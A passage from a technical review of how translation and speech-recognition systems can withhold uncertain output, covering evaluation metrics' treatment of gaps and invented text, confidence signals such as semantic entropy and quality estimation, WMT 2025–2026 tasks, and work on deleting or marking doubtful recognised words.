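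The metrics differed in how they scored empty output and invented text. UvA-MT gave empty output its lowest scores, while MetricX-25 scored it near the middle of its range for real translations. A third metric, mr7.2.1, gave most empty outputs very low scores but put some of the longer segments in the top half of its range. For invented text, mr7.2.1 gave every item 0. UvA-MT and another metric, Polycand-2, gave longer inventions higher scores, and some of the longest came close to the middle of the range for real translations.

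Ten items of each kind are enough to show that a metric can behave this way, but not how often it does. Still, UvA-MT's combination is the worst one for noisy input, because the score would rise when the translation system filled a silence with a long invented passage and fall when it left a gap.

Knowles and colleagues also scored six deliberately weak systems, saved at different stages of training. The weakest produced almost entirely unreadable, repetitive text, yet UvA-MT scored it about as highly as the strong systems in the competition. This may be because UvA-MT's score is the average probability that a language model assigns to the output's tokens, and a model can assign a high probability to each new repeat, as happens when Whisper gets stuck in a loop. MetricX-25 and the reference-free version of COMET were also unreliable at ranking the weakest systems.

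### When only part of a sentence is missing

Most gaps are smaller than a sentence. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) made 1,031 pairs of translations that differ by a single error and measured how much each metric's score changed. They standardised the changes within each metric, so 0 is that metric's average drop in score across all the pairs and higher numbers mean larger drops.

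COMET was more sensitive than average to a missing object (0.40) and less sensitive than average to a wrong word (−0.17). GEMBA, which uses a language model to grade the translation, was more sensitive to the wrong word than to the missing object (0.87 against 0.15 in the version that gives a direct score using a reference). A version of MetricX, like COMET, was more sensitive to the missing object (0.70) than to the wrong word (0.21). These figures don't give a break-even chance, because the omissions and the wrong words were in different places, and even below-average sensitivity can mean a real penalty. But they suggest that the choice of metric could determine whether a system that leaves words out scores better or worse than one that guesses.

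Some metrics detect partial omissions poorly. *M2PO* (2025) tested metrics on HalOmi, a benchmark of hallucinated and incomplete translations. When the test included partial omissions, the performance of KIWI-XXL, a large reference-free metric, dropped by 11.60 points, and that of XCOMET, a relative of COMET, dropped by 10.78. A system may therefore lose few points for silently omitting text, and more for putting a visible marker in its place, because the marker is unusual text that the metric can detect.

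In long recordings, the system's sentence breaks often differ from the reference's, so software has to divide the output into pieces that match the reference before any metric runs. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) examined a common tool for this, mwerSegmenter, in a version that doesn't allow an empty piece. If the system withholds a sentence, the tool can fill the space with text from well-translated neighbouring sentences, which lowers their scores too. The tool merges an invented sentence into a neighbouring one, where the metric may miss it.

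Human scoring doesn't necessarily solve this. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied eight language models in the 2024 WMT competition, some of which refused to translate certain segments, offered several translations or added comments. Removing every segment where any model did this, less than 13% of the total, changed the rankings. An automatic metric placed Gemini 1.5 Pro in the top group for two of eight languages with those segments and for six without them. When human annotators scored errors in the German translations, removing the segments lowered Gemini's average penalty from 2.20 to 1.36, while GPT-4's barely changed, from 1.58 to 1.59.

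The annotators most often labelled these unusual outputs as additions, omissions or non-translations, with penalties of 5 to 25 points. The refusals mostly concerned harmful or copyrighted text, or items such as web addresses, so they aren't abstentions in the sense used here. The alternative translations are closer to abstentions. Models offered them mainly for short segments with too little context to settle the meaning, much like "fifty or fifteen (unclear)" for the muffled dose. Briakou and colleagues call for evaluations that allow for such answers, but don't say how to score a refusal.

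### RAS, a metric with a price for gaps

Speech recognition does have a metric designed for marked gaps. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, let a recogniser print a placeholder where it can't make out the words, and score the transcript as

RAS = C / N − g / N

Here C is the number of words transcribed correctly and N is the number of words in the reference. The penalty g is 1 for each substituted, missing or added word, and α for each reference word that a placeholder covers, with α between 0 and 1. One placeholder can cover several words in a row, so the recogniser doesn't need to count the words it missed.

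Huang and colleagues set α at 0.5064. In the ten-word example, a right guess scores 1, a marked gap scores 0.849, and a wrong guess or a silent omission scores 0.8. This is the only metric discussed here that scores a marked gap higher than a silent omission. A guess scores the same on average as a marked gap when its chance of being right is (1 − α)/2, or about 25%.

That threshold is still low. Even if α were close to 0, so that gaps carried almost no penalty, the break-even chance would be just under 50%, so no permitted value of α can produce the roughly 90% that the muffled dose needed. The formula as printed also seems to contain a mistake, because it lets a placeholder cover zero words without penalty, although a separate term is supposed to add a penalty of α in that case. A recogniser could then scatter placeholders between words with almost no penalty, and any that happened to fall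 on a missing word would halve the penalty for that word.

The value of α came from a listening test. People heard clips of medical speech and noisy meetings, and saw the correct transcript and two others. One had recognition errors, and the other had placeholders in place of those errors and a few correct words. People chose which of these two they considered more reliable, and Huang and colleagues picked the α that best predicted 980 choices by 42 people.

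Asking listeners which transcript is more reliable is reasonable, but their answers don't show which is more useful or what someone would do after reading it. The listeners could also see the correct words, so they weren't at risk of being misled. Their preference for placeholders may have been weak. At the average difference in RAS between the two transcripts, 0.0461, the fitted formula gives only a 51% chance that a person picks the one with placeholders. A clinic would do better to set its own value than to borrow this one.

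### Training Whisper to print placeholders

Huang and colleagues then trained Whisper-Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, in two stages. They first ran it on the training recordings, replaced the mistakes in its transcripts with placeholders, and trained it to reproduce the edited transcripts. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced eight transcripts of each clip and learned to favour those with higher RAS.

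They compared this model with the original and a simple alternative that replaces words whose confidence falls below a threshold. The last row of the table shows the results when the correct transcript is used to find the original model's mistakes and replace them with placeholders. TALCS is a collection of speech that switches between English and Mandarin.

| System | RAS on clean read English | RAS on TALCS |
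|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.860 | −0.109 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.865 | −0.065 |
| Trained with placeholders | 0.881 | 0.479 |
| Original with its mistakes replaced | 0.903 | 0.377 |

On clean English, the share of words transcribed correctly barely changed (93.6% to 93.8%), so nearly all of the gain came from lower penalties, as we would expect if the model had learned to replace errors with placeholders. The model closed about half the distance to the last row, while the confidence threshold closed about a tenth. The best thresholds were typically between 0.1 and 0.3, which fits a break-even probability of 25%.

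The larger gain on TALCS is harder to interpret because the trained model also became better at recognising mixed speech. The share of words it got right rose from 58.7% to 73.9%, and it beat even the original model's output with every mistake replaced by a placeholder, which abstention alone could not achieve. Huang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same recordings without placeholders, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from abstention and how much from better recognition.

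The results on noisy speech raise the same doubt. Huang and colleagues added white noise, a steady hiss, to the read English at four levels. When speech and noise were equally loud, training improved RAS by 0.266, compared with 0.021 on clean speech. The larger gain is encouraging, since placeholders should help most in noise, but the researchers also made noisy training sets, so some of the improvement may have come from training on noisy speech.

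In reinforcement learning, the penalty a metric gives to gaps also affects how a system behaves. On TALCS, the second stage raised the share of correct words from 65.2% to 73.9%, but also the penalty per reference word from 0.247 to 0.294. Huang and colleagues explain that the model had learned to output more words and accept more errors because the reward for the extra correct words outweighed the penalty for the errors. With a reward that penalized errors heavily, the same training could have made the model more cautious.

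### What a fair translation metric would need

RAS can't be applied directly to translation, because it assumes that the transcript has the same words in the same order as the speech. A German verb can have a prefix at the end of the sentence. "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten ein" tells the patient to take the tablets, while "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten mit" means to take them along. If a cough hides the last word, the uncertain part of the English translation is the verb, near the beginning. A metric would need to match each gap to the part of the source it stands for. Otherwise it couldn't distinguish a gap left for inaudible speech from one left because the passage was hard to translate.

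It would also have to charge for gaps in a way that doesn't depend on the reference's wording. "Before the meal" and "before eating" say the same thing, but a gap covering the first would cost three words and a gap covering the second only two. Counting segments of the source avoids this. With L and g again as the costs of an error and a gap, the score could be

(right segments − L × wrong segments − g × marked gaps) / all segments

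This scoring has the same break-even chance of being right as Chow's rule with a penalty for gaps, (L − g)/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong guess and g is the penalty for a gap. A clinic could therefore choose penalties that set the break-even chance at 90%. Silent omissions would need their own penalty, presumably closer to L than to g when the reader might act on the remaining text. The metric would also have to avoid penalizing the words around a gap, whereas BLEU penalizes every n-gram that touches one.

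It is difficult to decide whether a translated segment is right, since most sentences have many good translations. A learned metric could do this if it were trained on translations with marked gaps, scored by people who had to use them. No established translation metric seems to work this way. WMT's *Task description* for its 2026 evaluation competition lists three tasks, none of them about gaps: finding errors, predicting quality scores and detecting segments without errors.

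For whole sentences, a developer can use existing metrics by scoring only the released sentences and reporting coverage beside the result, as on a risk-coverage curve. For gaps within a sentence, it is worth testing the metric first. The developer can take a few hundred good translations and make three copies of each, one with a wrong word, one with a silent omission and one with a marker in the same place. The scores give the break-even chance, which is the probability of being right at which a guess scores as well on average as a gap. If that is 3%, tuning the system on the metric will teach it to guess even when it is very likely to be wrong.

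## Signals that a translation should not be trusted

A system that translates a new voice message or scanned page has no reference translation to check its output against, so it has to use a confidence score to decide whether to abstain. It computes this score from the source, the output and any models it can run. A good score ranks correct segments above incorrect ones. On noisy input, the score also has to fall when the audio or page image no longer supports the output, even if the output still reads well.

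### Token probability

The score that takes the least computation comes from the probabilities that the decoder assigned to its own tokens. The decoder already computes these while translating, but the system has to combine them into one number. The table shows three ways to do this for three invented sentences.

| Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens at 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
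| 20 tokens at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 19 tokens at 0.99, and a dose at 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The product of the token probabilities penalizes length, so it can rank a translation with five low-probability tokens above one with twenty tokens of fairly high probability. Part of this penalty is undeserved, because a long sentence has many good translations that share the probability, and each one gets a low product even if it is acceptable.

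The geometric mean, which is the average log-probability in another form, removes the effect of length. But it gives the same 0.95 to a sentence with no serious doubt and to one where the dose has a probability of only 0.4. The lowest token probability flags the dose, but it would also flag a harmless choice between "start" and "begin" if each had a probability of 0.5. All three numbers measure how sure the model is of its wording, which is only loosely related to whether the meaning is right. In heavy noise, they are also too high because of the overconfidence that Huo and colleagues measured in Whisper.

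*UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task* (Wu and Monz, 2025) tries to make a translation model's probabilities better reflect translation quality. GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 translations of each source text, and CometKiwi-XXL, a model that predicts human ratings, scored them. Wu and Monz then trained the translation model to give higher log-probabilities to translations with higher scores, and to produce the best-scoring ones. The model's confidence score is still the average log-probability of the translation's tokens.

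In trials on English-to-German translations from 2022, a model with 13 billion parameters trained this way matched human rankings more closely than the standard CometKiwi. Using a larger model without this training made little difference. The method needs no new human ratings, but it still depends on the older ratings used to train CometKiwi.

Wu and Monz also found that their model gave much higher scores to its own translations than to other systems'. This needn't matter for a system that scores only its own output, as long as it ranks its good translations above its bad ones. But a threshold chosen on other systems' translations would be too lenient for its own.

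### Agreement among samples

A system can also translate the same input several times, picking each token at random according to its probability, and check whether the results agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, first groups the samples by meaning. If pₖ is the share of samples in group k, then

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose a system produces ten translations of the muffled dose message, all worded differently. Six say "fifty" and four say "fifteen". If every wording counts as its own group, the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A clear message would get the same entropy if its ten translations all said "fifteen" in different words. Grouping by meaning gives 0.97 bits for the muffled message and 0 for the clear one, so a choice between synonyms such as "start" and "begin" no longer raises the entropy.

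This method requires ten translations instead of one, plus a model that compares up to 45 pairs of them. The grouping can also be wrong. If the comparing model treats "take fifty milligrams" and "take fifteen milligrams" as equivalent, the entropy drops to 0 and the warning disappears.

Noise causes a more basic problem, because agreement between samples only shows that the model would give the same answer again. If a cough hides the day of an appointment but the model still gives "Monday" a probability of 0.99, as in the earlier example, all ten samples will be "Monday" about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), giving an entropy of 0. Sampling is good at detecting noise that leaves several readings plausible, but it misses noise that leads the model to one familiar phrase, which seems to be what happens when Whisper transcribes silence as "thank you for watching".

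### Expected utility

Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the same kind of samples to choose an output. Instead of the most probable translation, it picks the one that is most similar on average to all the others. For n samples y₁…yₙ and a similarity measure u, the expected utility of a candidate y′ is

U(y′) = [u(y₁, y′) + … + u(yₙ, y′)] / n

The highest value of U can also serve as a confidence score, since it is low when the samples have little in common. This method doesn't need a model to sort the samples into groups, but the result depends heavily on u. Suppose the dose message has twenty words, u is the share of words that two versions have in common, and the ten samples differ only in the dose. The expected utility of the "fifty" version is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98. A clear message whose ten samples each differ from the others in two harmless words gets only 0.91. The score therefore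 ranks the dangerous message as safer, for much the same reason that BLEU barely penalizes a single wrong word.

Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) tested expected utility for selective prediction in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*. They trained small German-to-English models from scratch on IWSLT14, a standard set of TED talks, and used BLEU as the similarity measure. They ranked the test sentences by either the expected utility of the chosen translation or the total expected utility of all candidates, then evaluated progressively smaller shares from the top of the ranking. Using the total worked slightly better.

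How the candidates were produced mattered more. With random sampling, the score was reliable even for a single model, and adding models improved it. With beam search, the single-model score failed completely, likely because it returns near-copies of one translation, which agree with one another however poor the input is. Combining separately trained models largely solved this, presumably because they make different mistakes.

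The combined models also translated better when they didn't abstain at all. With the same number of comparisons, combining four separately trained models raised the BLEU score from 34.5 to 36.0 with sampling and from 36.1 to 38.3 with beam search. Taking four slightly different models from a single training run requires less training, but it brought no consistent gain for models trained from scratch.

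Comparing every translation with every other takes a lot of computation. Four models with ten translations each give 40 candidates and 1,600 comparisons, or 400 if each model's translations are compared only with one another. The experiment used ordinary test sentences, so it doesn't show how well the ranking works on noisy input. Extra models would help with the hidden appointment only if they had learned different patterns, and models trained on the same messages would all have learned to predict Monday.

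### Models that grade the translation

Quality estimation bases the decision on a separate model, which uses the source and the translation to predict the rating a person would give. COMETKiwi, a widely used example, was trained on human ratings of earlier translations. It needs only one extra run of a fairly small model per segment, but someone has to collect the ratings first. A developer without ratings can instead prompt a general language model to grade each translation, usually from 0 to 100. This takes no training, but the developer pays for every segment the model processes.

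WMT's 2025 evaluation competition included both kinds of grader, along with Wu and Monz's probability score. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) also includes two deliberately weakened baselines, one given only the source and the other only the translation.

In the table, pair accuracy is how often a score ranked two translations of the same source in the same order as a human rater, averaged over 14 language pairs. The other columns give each score's F1 for detecting catastrophic translations, meaning those that a person rated below 10 out of 100.

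| Score | Pair accuracy | Catastrophes, Serbian | Catastrophes, Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | – | 86% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.489 | 74% | 39% |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.352 | 73% | 61% |
| Wu and Monz's probability score | 0.464 | 69% | 49% |
| COMETKiwi | 0.484 | 55% | 58% |
| Translation only | 0.494 | 32% | 54% |
| Source only | 0.193 | 8% | 18% |

A baseline without access to the source had slightly higher pair accuracy than COMETKiwi, which uses the source. A metric can therefore achieve respectable pair accuracy from the Serbian, Czech or Chinese text alone, though this doesn't mean that COMETKiwi ignores the source. This is a problem for noisy input because invented text is often fluent. Lavie and colleagues also report that the competition's specially designed tests exposed a bias toward fluent text unrelated to the source.

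Pair accuracy is a poor way to choose a score for a system that abstains, because it compares only translations of the same sentence. Such a system has to compare the safety of its translations of different sentences. A score could rank five translations of every sentence perfectly and still rate bad translations of easy sentences above good translations of hard ones, in which case no single threshold would separate the good translations from the bad.

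Detecting catastrophic errors is closer to what a system needs when deciding whether to abstain, and the scores rank very differently on that task. Claude 4 had the second-lowest pair accuracy in the table but the best average detection of any automatic score across the six languages tested. Wu and Monz's score had the lowest overall average of any main entry that covered all the languages, but it came sixth among the automatic scores at detecting catastrophic errors.

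Many of these failures were in the wrong script, dialect or language, such as Serbian in Latin letters when the instructions called for Cyrillic. A model probably gives Latin letters a low probability when the text should be in Cyrillic, which would explain why the probability score worked well here. But repetitive nonsense received high probability scores in the test by Knowles and colleagues, so the score isn't a reliable signal for every kind of severe failure.

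These detection figures are also optimistic, because each score was evaluated at the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data itself. The Egyptian Arabic figures are nearly meaningless. The source-only baseline reached an F1 of 76%, but a system that flagged every translation would do the same if 61% of them were catastrophic (2 × 0.61 / 1.61 ≈ 0.76). Several language models also scored 76% or 77%.

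Language models were much better at grading whole translation systems than single segments. GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 at ranking systems, equal to the best result in the competition, because errors in individual grades tend to cancel out over many segments. They don't cancel out for an abstaining system, which acts on each grade separately. The prompt also matters. GEMBA-v2, which ran on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, had a pair accuracy of 0.533.

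### Finding the doubtful words

A grade for a whole sentence doesn't show which word a system should withhold. WMT25 had a task for this, in which systems marked the characters that were wrong. Precision was the share of flagged characters that a human had also marked, and recall was the share of human-marked characters that the system flagged. A match earned half credit if the system confused a major error with a minor one.

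| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GemSpanEval (a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model) | 27.7% | 10.9% |
| XCOMET-XXL (a relative of COMET) | 21.0% | 12.6% |
| AIP (prompted OpenAI reasoning models) | 9.8% | 20.2% |
| Second human | 39% | 41% |

(The figures for the second human are averages of the 14 language pairs that had one. The findings paper prints 47% and 48%, which don't match its own rows.)

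A system that withheld everything GemSpanEval flagged would mostly withhold text that the human annotator accepted, while nearly nine-tenths of the text the annotator marked as wrong would still reach the reader. Lavie and colleagues conclude that no automatic detector balanced precision and recall as well as a second human annotator did. But human annotators often disagreed too. The second annotator's F1 was only about 12% for translations from English into Japanese and Chinese, compared with 93% for Maasai, where annotators often marked an entire segment as wrong.

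The results also depend on whether the organisers count characters or whole errors. Suppose a translation contains two errors, a wrong dose of five characters and an invented sentence of 95 characters. A detector that finds only the invented sentence has a recall of 95% by characters and 50% by errors. One that finds only the wrong dose has a recall of 5% by characters and 50% by errors.

In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) object to counting characters because human annotators mark each error once, whatever its length. They propose matching each flagged stretch of text with at most one human-marked error, giving partial credit for partial overlap, and weighting all errors equally. They applied this rule to the two WMT25 language pairs with the most detailed annotation, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. The next table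 compares their results with the averages of the official figures for the same two pairs.

| Detector | Precision by character | Recall by character | Precision by error | Recall by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | 6.6% | 33.8% | 35.2% | 10.3% |
| GemSpanEval | 21.5% | 14.0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |

AIP appears to flag errors liberally and GemSpanEval cautiously by the official count, but counting by error reverses this. AIP's developers told their models to flag only what they were confident was wrong, so the count by error fits their intentions better. Perrella and colleagues also dropped the half-credit rule, but that rule scales precision and recall by the same factor, so it can't explain the reversal. The most likely explanation is that AIP flagged few spans, some of them very long.

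Averaging changes the ranking even more. AutoLQA-4.1, a fine-tuned OpenAI model, came last of 13 detectors when Perrella and colleagues pooled all the errors in the test set, and first when they calculated F1 for each translation and averaged the results. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B came first with pooling and tenth with averaging. When a translation has no marked errors, a detector that flags nothing gets a perfect F1 of 1. In one of the older test sets they examined, 77% of translations had no marked errors, so a detector that never flagged anything would average 0.77.

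Perrella and colleagues confirmed the problem by deleting alarms at random, which raised the score averaged per translation but lowered the pooled score. They also found that under a lenient rule that accepts any overlap, detectors could improve their scores by flagging longer stretches. They recommend pooling with partial credit. Under that method, Qwen3 had the best F1, at only 22.4%, with 17.4% precision and 31.5% recall.

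The gap between people and models may be smaller than it appears in the WMT25 table. Two older test sets had each translation annotated by three people. On the 2022 English to German set, two human evaluators scored 43.6% and 41.3%, while the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 31.1%. On the 2023 Chinese to English set, the same model scored 40.0%, between the human scores of 39.8% and 42.1%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

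Counting each error once is better for a system that leaves gaps, because a wrong dose then counts as much as an invented sentence. But a wrong dose still counts no more than a clumsy preposition.

### Segments with no errors at all

In 2026, WMT added a task that is close to selective prediction. Without using a reference translation, a system must decide whether each translation is free of errors and so could be published without a check. WMT (2026) counts a segment as error-free if human annotators gave it at least 85 points out of 100 and marked no errors in it. Breaking an instruction supplied with the text counts as an error. The competition covered 21 language pairs, according to WMT's overview.

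The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let TP be the number of error-free segments that the system accepts, FP the flawed ones it accepts, TN the flawed ones it rejects and FN the error-free ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews coefficient is 1 if every decision is right, about 0 if the decisions are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every decision is wrong. WMT chose this measure because it expected one class to be much more common than the other. One WMT baseline, "always-negative", rejects every segment. If 70 of 100 segments contain errors, this baseline is right 70% of the time, even though no translation reaches the reader. Its Matthews coefficient is 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

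Suppose 30 of 100 segments are error-free and a developer compares a strict detector with a loose one. The last column subtracts four points for each flawed segment the detector accepts.

| Detector | Accepted | Error-free among them | MCC | Right − 4 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict | 20 | 17 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Loose | 40 | 26 | 0.62 | −30 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 30 | 0 | −250 |

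The loose detector has the better Matthews coefficient, but a reader who loses four points per error would be better off with no translations than with the ones it accepts. The coefficient measures how closely decisions match the labels and, like F1, doesn't account for how much harm an error does. WMT also planned to report precision and recall. Recall in this task is the share of error-free segments that the system accepts, so the strict detector has a recall of 17/30, although the reader gets correct translations of only 17 of the 100 segments.

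Still, the task tests whether a system can apply its standard to different source texts, which pair accuracy does not. For an entry described in *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) asked GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, to grade each translation without listing its errors, and accepted those above a threshold. WMT had changed its annotation method, so a threshold that suited earlier data might not suit the new labels. They therefore looked for prompts whose Matthews coefficient stayed high over a wide range of thresholds, rather than ones with a higher but narrower peak. Noise can also make a threshold unsuitable by shifting a model's grades.

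Grading the official test set took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens, even though Garland and Berger reduced both by sending up to 20 segments at a time. Another entry, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), bases its decision on individual errors instead of a grade. It runs GPT-4.1 mini three times, merges the errors found, and accepts a segment only if none remain.

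Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a listing of the programme for the WMT conference in Budapest in late October 2026, includes the organisers' findings under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". This is encouraging for anyone who has to grade every segment of a long recording, but a model that grades ordinary translations well on average may not give useful warnings about damaged ones.

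### Testing the scores on damaged input

A score can only reflect damage that is detectable in the input to the model computing it. In the message about the tablets, the recogniser transcribed a cough as *vor* ("before"). A quality estimation model can't detect this error by comparing the transcript with the translation, because both contain the same wrong word. A language model acting as judge has the same problem. Translating the transcript ten times doesn't help either, because all ten translations start from that word.

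The system's confidence in a translation therefore has to include the recogniser's uncertainty. If the recogniser gives *vor* a probability of 0.6 and the translator is right 98% of the time when the transcript is right, the chance that "before" is correct is about 0.59, although the translator's own score would suggest 0.98. The system can also sample ten transcripts and translate each one. Some translations will then contain "before" and others "after", and semantic entropy can measure the disagreement.

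This information is easily lost, as it was in WMT's 2025 evaluation. The speech material consisted of audio with uncorrected automatic transcripts, but the evaluation systems received only text. In a related task, systems had to correct translations using quality scores and marked errors, and only one submission improved the translations of speech. Lavie and colleagues suggest that text derived from audio or images may need a different approach. The 2026 test format has fields for a video and a screenshot, so a grader may be able to check more than the transcript.

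Even a test on noisy recordings can mislead if the developer mixes them with clean ones. Suppose the test has 100 clean segments, of which the system gets 95 right, and 100 noisy ones, of which it gets 45 right. A score that simply gives 0.9 to every clean segment and 0.4 to every noisy one never looks at the translation. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

(95 × 55 + ½ × (95 × 5 + 45 × 55)) / (140 × 60) ≈ 0.80

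A confidence score that only measures loudness can look good because it identifies bad recordings. Within a single noisy recording, however, its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't choose which segments to withhold. Developers should therefore report AUROC for each noise level as well as for the whole test.

A more direct test is to remove the evidence and see whether the score falls. A developer could take a few hundred recordings in which *vor* or *nach* is clearly audible, cover that word with noise, and compare the scores with and without the noise. If the score for "before" hardly changes once the word is inaudible, it was not measuring whether the sound supported the translation. The developer should look closely at the cases where the hidden word was the more common of the two, because the output will be right in both versions and accuracy alone would not reveal that the system had guessed.

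## Leaving out part of a sentence

A translation system can delete the doubtful words from a speech recogniser's output and translate the rest of the sentence, instead of leaving out the whole sentence. Bechet, Favre and Rouvier (2015) tested this in *Speech is silver, but silence is golden* by translating the same English speech into Iraqi Arabic with and without the doubtful words. This is probably the most direct comparison in speech translation between skipping doubtful words and guessing them, though the results are more mixed than the title suggests.

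### Deleting words before translation

The recordings were conversations collected for BOLT, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. The BOLT system could ask speakers to clarify, but it did so too often, which slowed the conversation. Bechet and colleagues therefore wanted to predict which recognition errors would harm the translation.

In their pipeline, a neural network first estimates how likely each recognised word is to be wrong. Its inputs include word probabilities from several recognisers, whose outputs tend to differ where one of them has made a mistake. A second model then groups the words that are likely to be wrong into segments, because a recogniser often turns one unfamiliar word into several wrong ones. In an earlier collection with many words missing from the recogniser's vocabulary, each missing word produced an average of 4.8 wrong words.

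The system next replaces the suspicious segment with a dummy symbol, XX, and parses the sentence to work out what kind of word XX stands for and what role it plays. A classifier uses this information and the confidence scores to predict whether deleting the segment would lower the translation error, raise it or make no difference. The researchers trained it on about 200,000 examples, which they made by translating a transcript with and without a segment and comparing both results with a translation of the correct transcript. The system deletes a segment if the classifier is confident enough that this will help or do no harm.

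In one example, the speaker says "we have to avoid a scandalous issue" and the recogniser outputs "we have to avoid this candle is issue". The pipeline classifies "candle is" as a noun modifying "issue" and deletes it, so the translator receives "we have to avoid this issue". The translation error rate (the number of word edits needed to turn the output into the reference translation, divided by the reference's length) falls from 10% to 6.6%.

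The deletion clearly improves the sentence, but the listener doesn't learn that the issue was scandalous or that anything was left out. The pipeline also missed another recognition error, the word "this", which now seems to refer to something the speakers have already discussed. If the translation had mentioned a candle, the listener would at least have known that something had gone wrong.

To find the most that deletion could achieve, Bechet and colleagues used the correct transcripts to delete every wrong word. This cut the translation error rate over 1,879 test utterances from 13.4% to 9.8%. The automatic pipeline reduced the error rate far less. The table covers only the utterances from which the pipeline deleted something.

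| Share of wrong words detected | Translation error before | Translation error after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.8% | 31.4% | −12.3% |
| 20% | 32.8% | 30.8% | −6.1% |
| 30% | 29.8% | 29.5% | −1% |

The gain shrinks because detecting more of the wrong words requires a lower threshold, which also makes the system delete more correct words. The extra utterances it changes are less badly damaged, as the second column shows, so deleting words improves them less. A version of the classifier trained to reduce recognition errors instead of translation errors did slightly better at the strictest setting (−13.9%) but made the translations 6.1% worse at the loosest.

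The perfect deletions lowered the recogniser's word error rate from 6.6% to 4.9%. This rate counts a wrong word and a missing one equally, so deleting a wrong word doesn't change it. The drop of 1.7 points must have come from removing surplus words that nobody had said, such as the extra word when "scandalous" became "candle is". Surplus words made up about a quarter of the recognition errors, and the translation error also fell by about a quarter. On these rough averages, a missing word hurt the translation about as much as a wrong one, and most of the gain came from removing surplus words.

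That near-tie is weak evidence about harm, since the translation error rate also counts a missing word and a wrong word equally. The reference was itself a machine translation, made from the correct transcript, because the researchers didn't yet have human translations of the whole test set. This isolates the damage from recognition errors, since the translator's own mistakes appear in both translations. But it also penalises any departure from the machine's wording, even an improvement, and it can't show whether an Iraqi listener would have understood.

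Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current recognisers and translators. More recent work tends to look for a better guess instead of removing the doubtful one. *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) passes several of the recogniser's candidate transcripts to the translator, and reports that combining them can significantly improve the translation. In *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures* (2024), Naderi, Hermann and colleagues let a language model correct only the transcripts that the recogniser was unsure of, to avoid introducing errors into good ones. This helped the weaker recognisers.

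### Closing the gap or keeping it open

Deleting a doubtful word joins the words on either side, which reverses the meaning if the deleted word was "not". The translator may also guess the missing word. In the clinic's German message, deleting the covered word leaves "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten dem Essen ein", which is ungrammatical because "dem Essen" needs a preposition. A translator trained to write fluent English may well add one and produce "Take the tablets with the meal". The recogniser has then abstained, but the system as a whole has guessed, and someone reading only the English can't tell.

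A placeholder in the source marks where words are missing. In "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten [?] dem Essen ein", the gap comes just before "dem Essen", so the translator can put a gap in the matching place in English, even when the word order changes. Bechet and colleagues used the placeholder XX for parsing. They retrained their grammar models to handle it, so the parser could detect that "candle is" stood where a noun should be. But they then deleted the segment instead of sending XX to the translator. An ordinary translation model has seen few such symbols and might copy, drop or try to translate one. A developer would probably have to train it on sources with placeholders and translations with matching gaps, much as Huang and colleagues trained Whisper to print placeholders in transcripts.

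A placeholder can also mark a word that the system will guess again, which is the opposite of abstaining. In *Audio-Conditioned Diffusion LLMs for ASR and Deliberation Processing* (2025), a language model takes a finished transcript, replaces the tokens it is least confident about with a mask symbol, and fills them in again from the audio and the surrounding words. Guessing again makes sense when the first pass missed something in the audio, but not when a cough covers the word completely.

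### Marking doubtful words in long recordings

The system can mark a doubtful word instead of removing it. Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Pisets*, a system that transcribes Russian lectures and interviews. They point out that refusing to transcribe unclear phrases can also be useful, because errors may spoil a later summary or damage someone's reputation, but Pisets so far only highlights such phrases.

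Bondarenko and colleagues compared Whisper's token probabilities with two kinds of disagreement. One was between Whisper and a second recogniser, which Pisets already runs to find where people are speaking. The other was between Whisper's transcripts of the original audio and of a version stretched by a third. Neither reliably beat the token probabilities. In seven lectures of 20 to 40 minutes, marking about 5% of the words caught 35% of the wrong ones, seven times as many as random marking would.

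That still leaves most of the errors unmarked. Suppose 7 in every 100 printed words are wrong, which is plausible given the system's word error rate of around 10%. Five marks would then catch about 2.5 of them, so half the marks would be false alarms and about 4.5 wrong words would look as reliable as the rest.

The 35% also excludes words that the recogniser missed, since there is nothing on the page to mark. Missed words can be as common as misheard ones. When Pisets took part in a public dictation of 276 words, it missed eight words, all at the ends of sentences, and misheard others in eight places.

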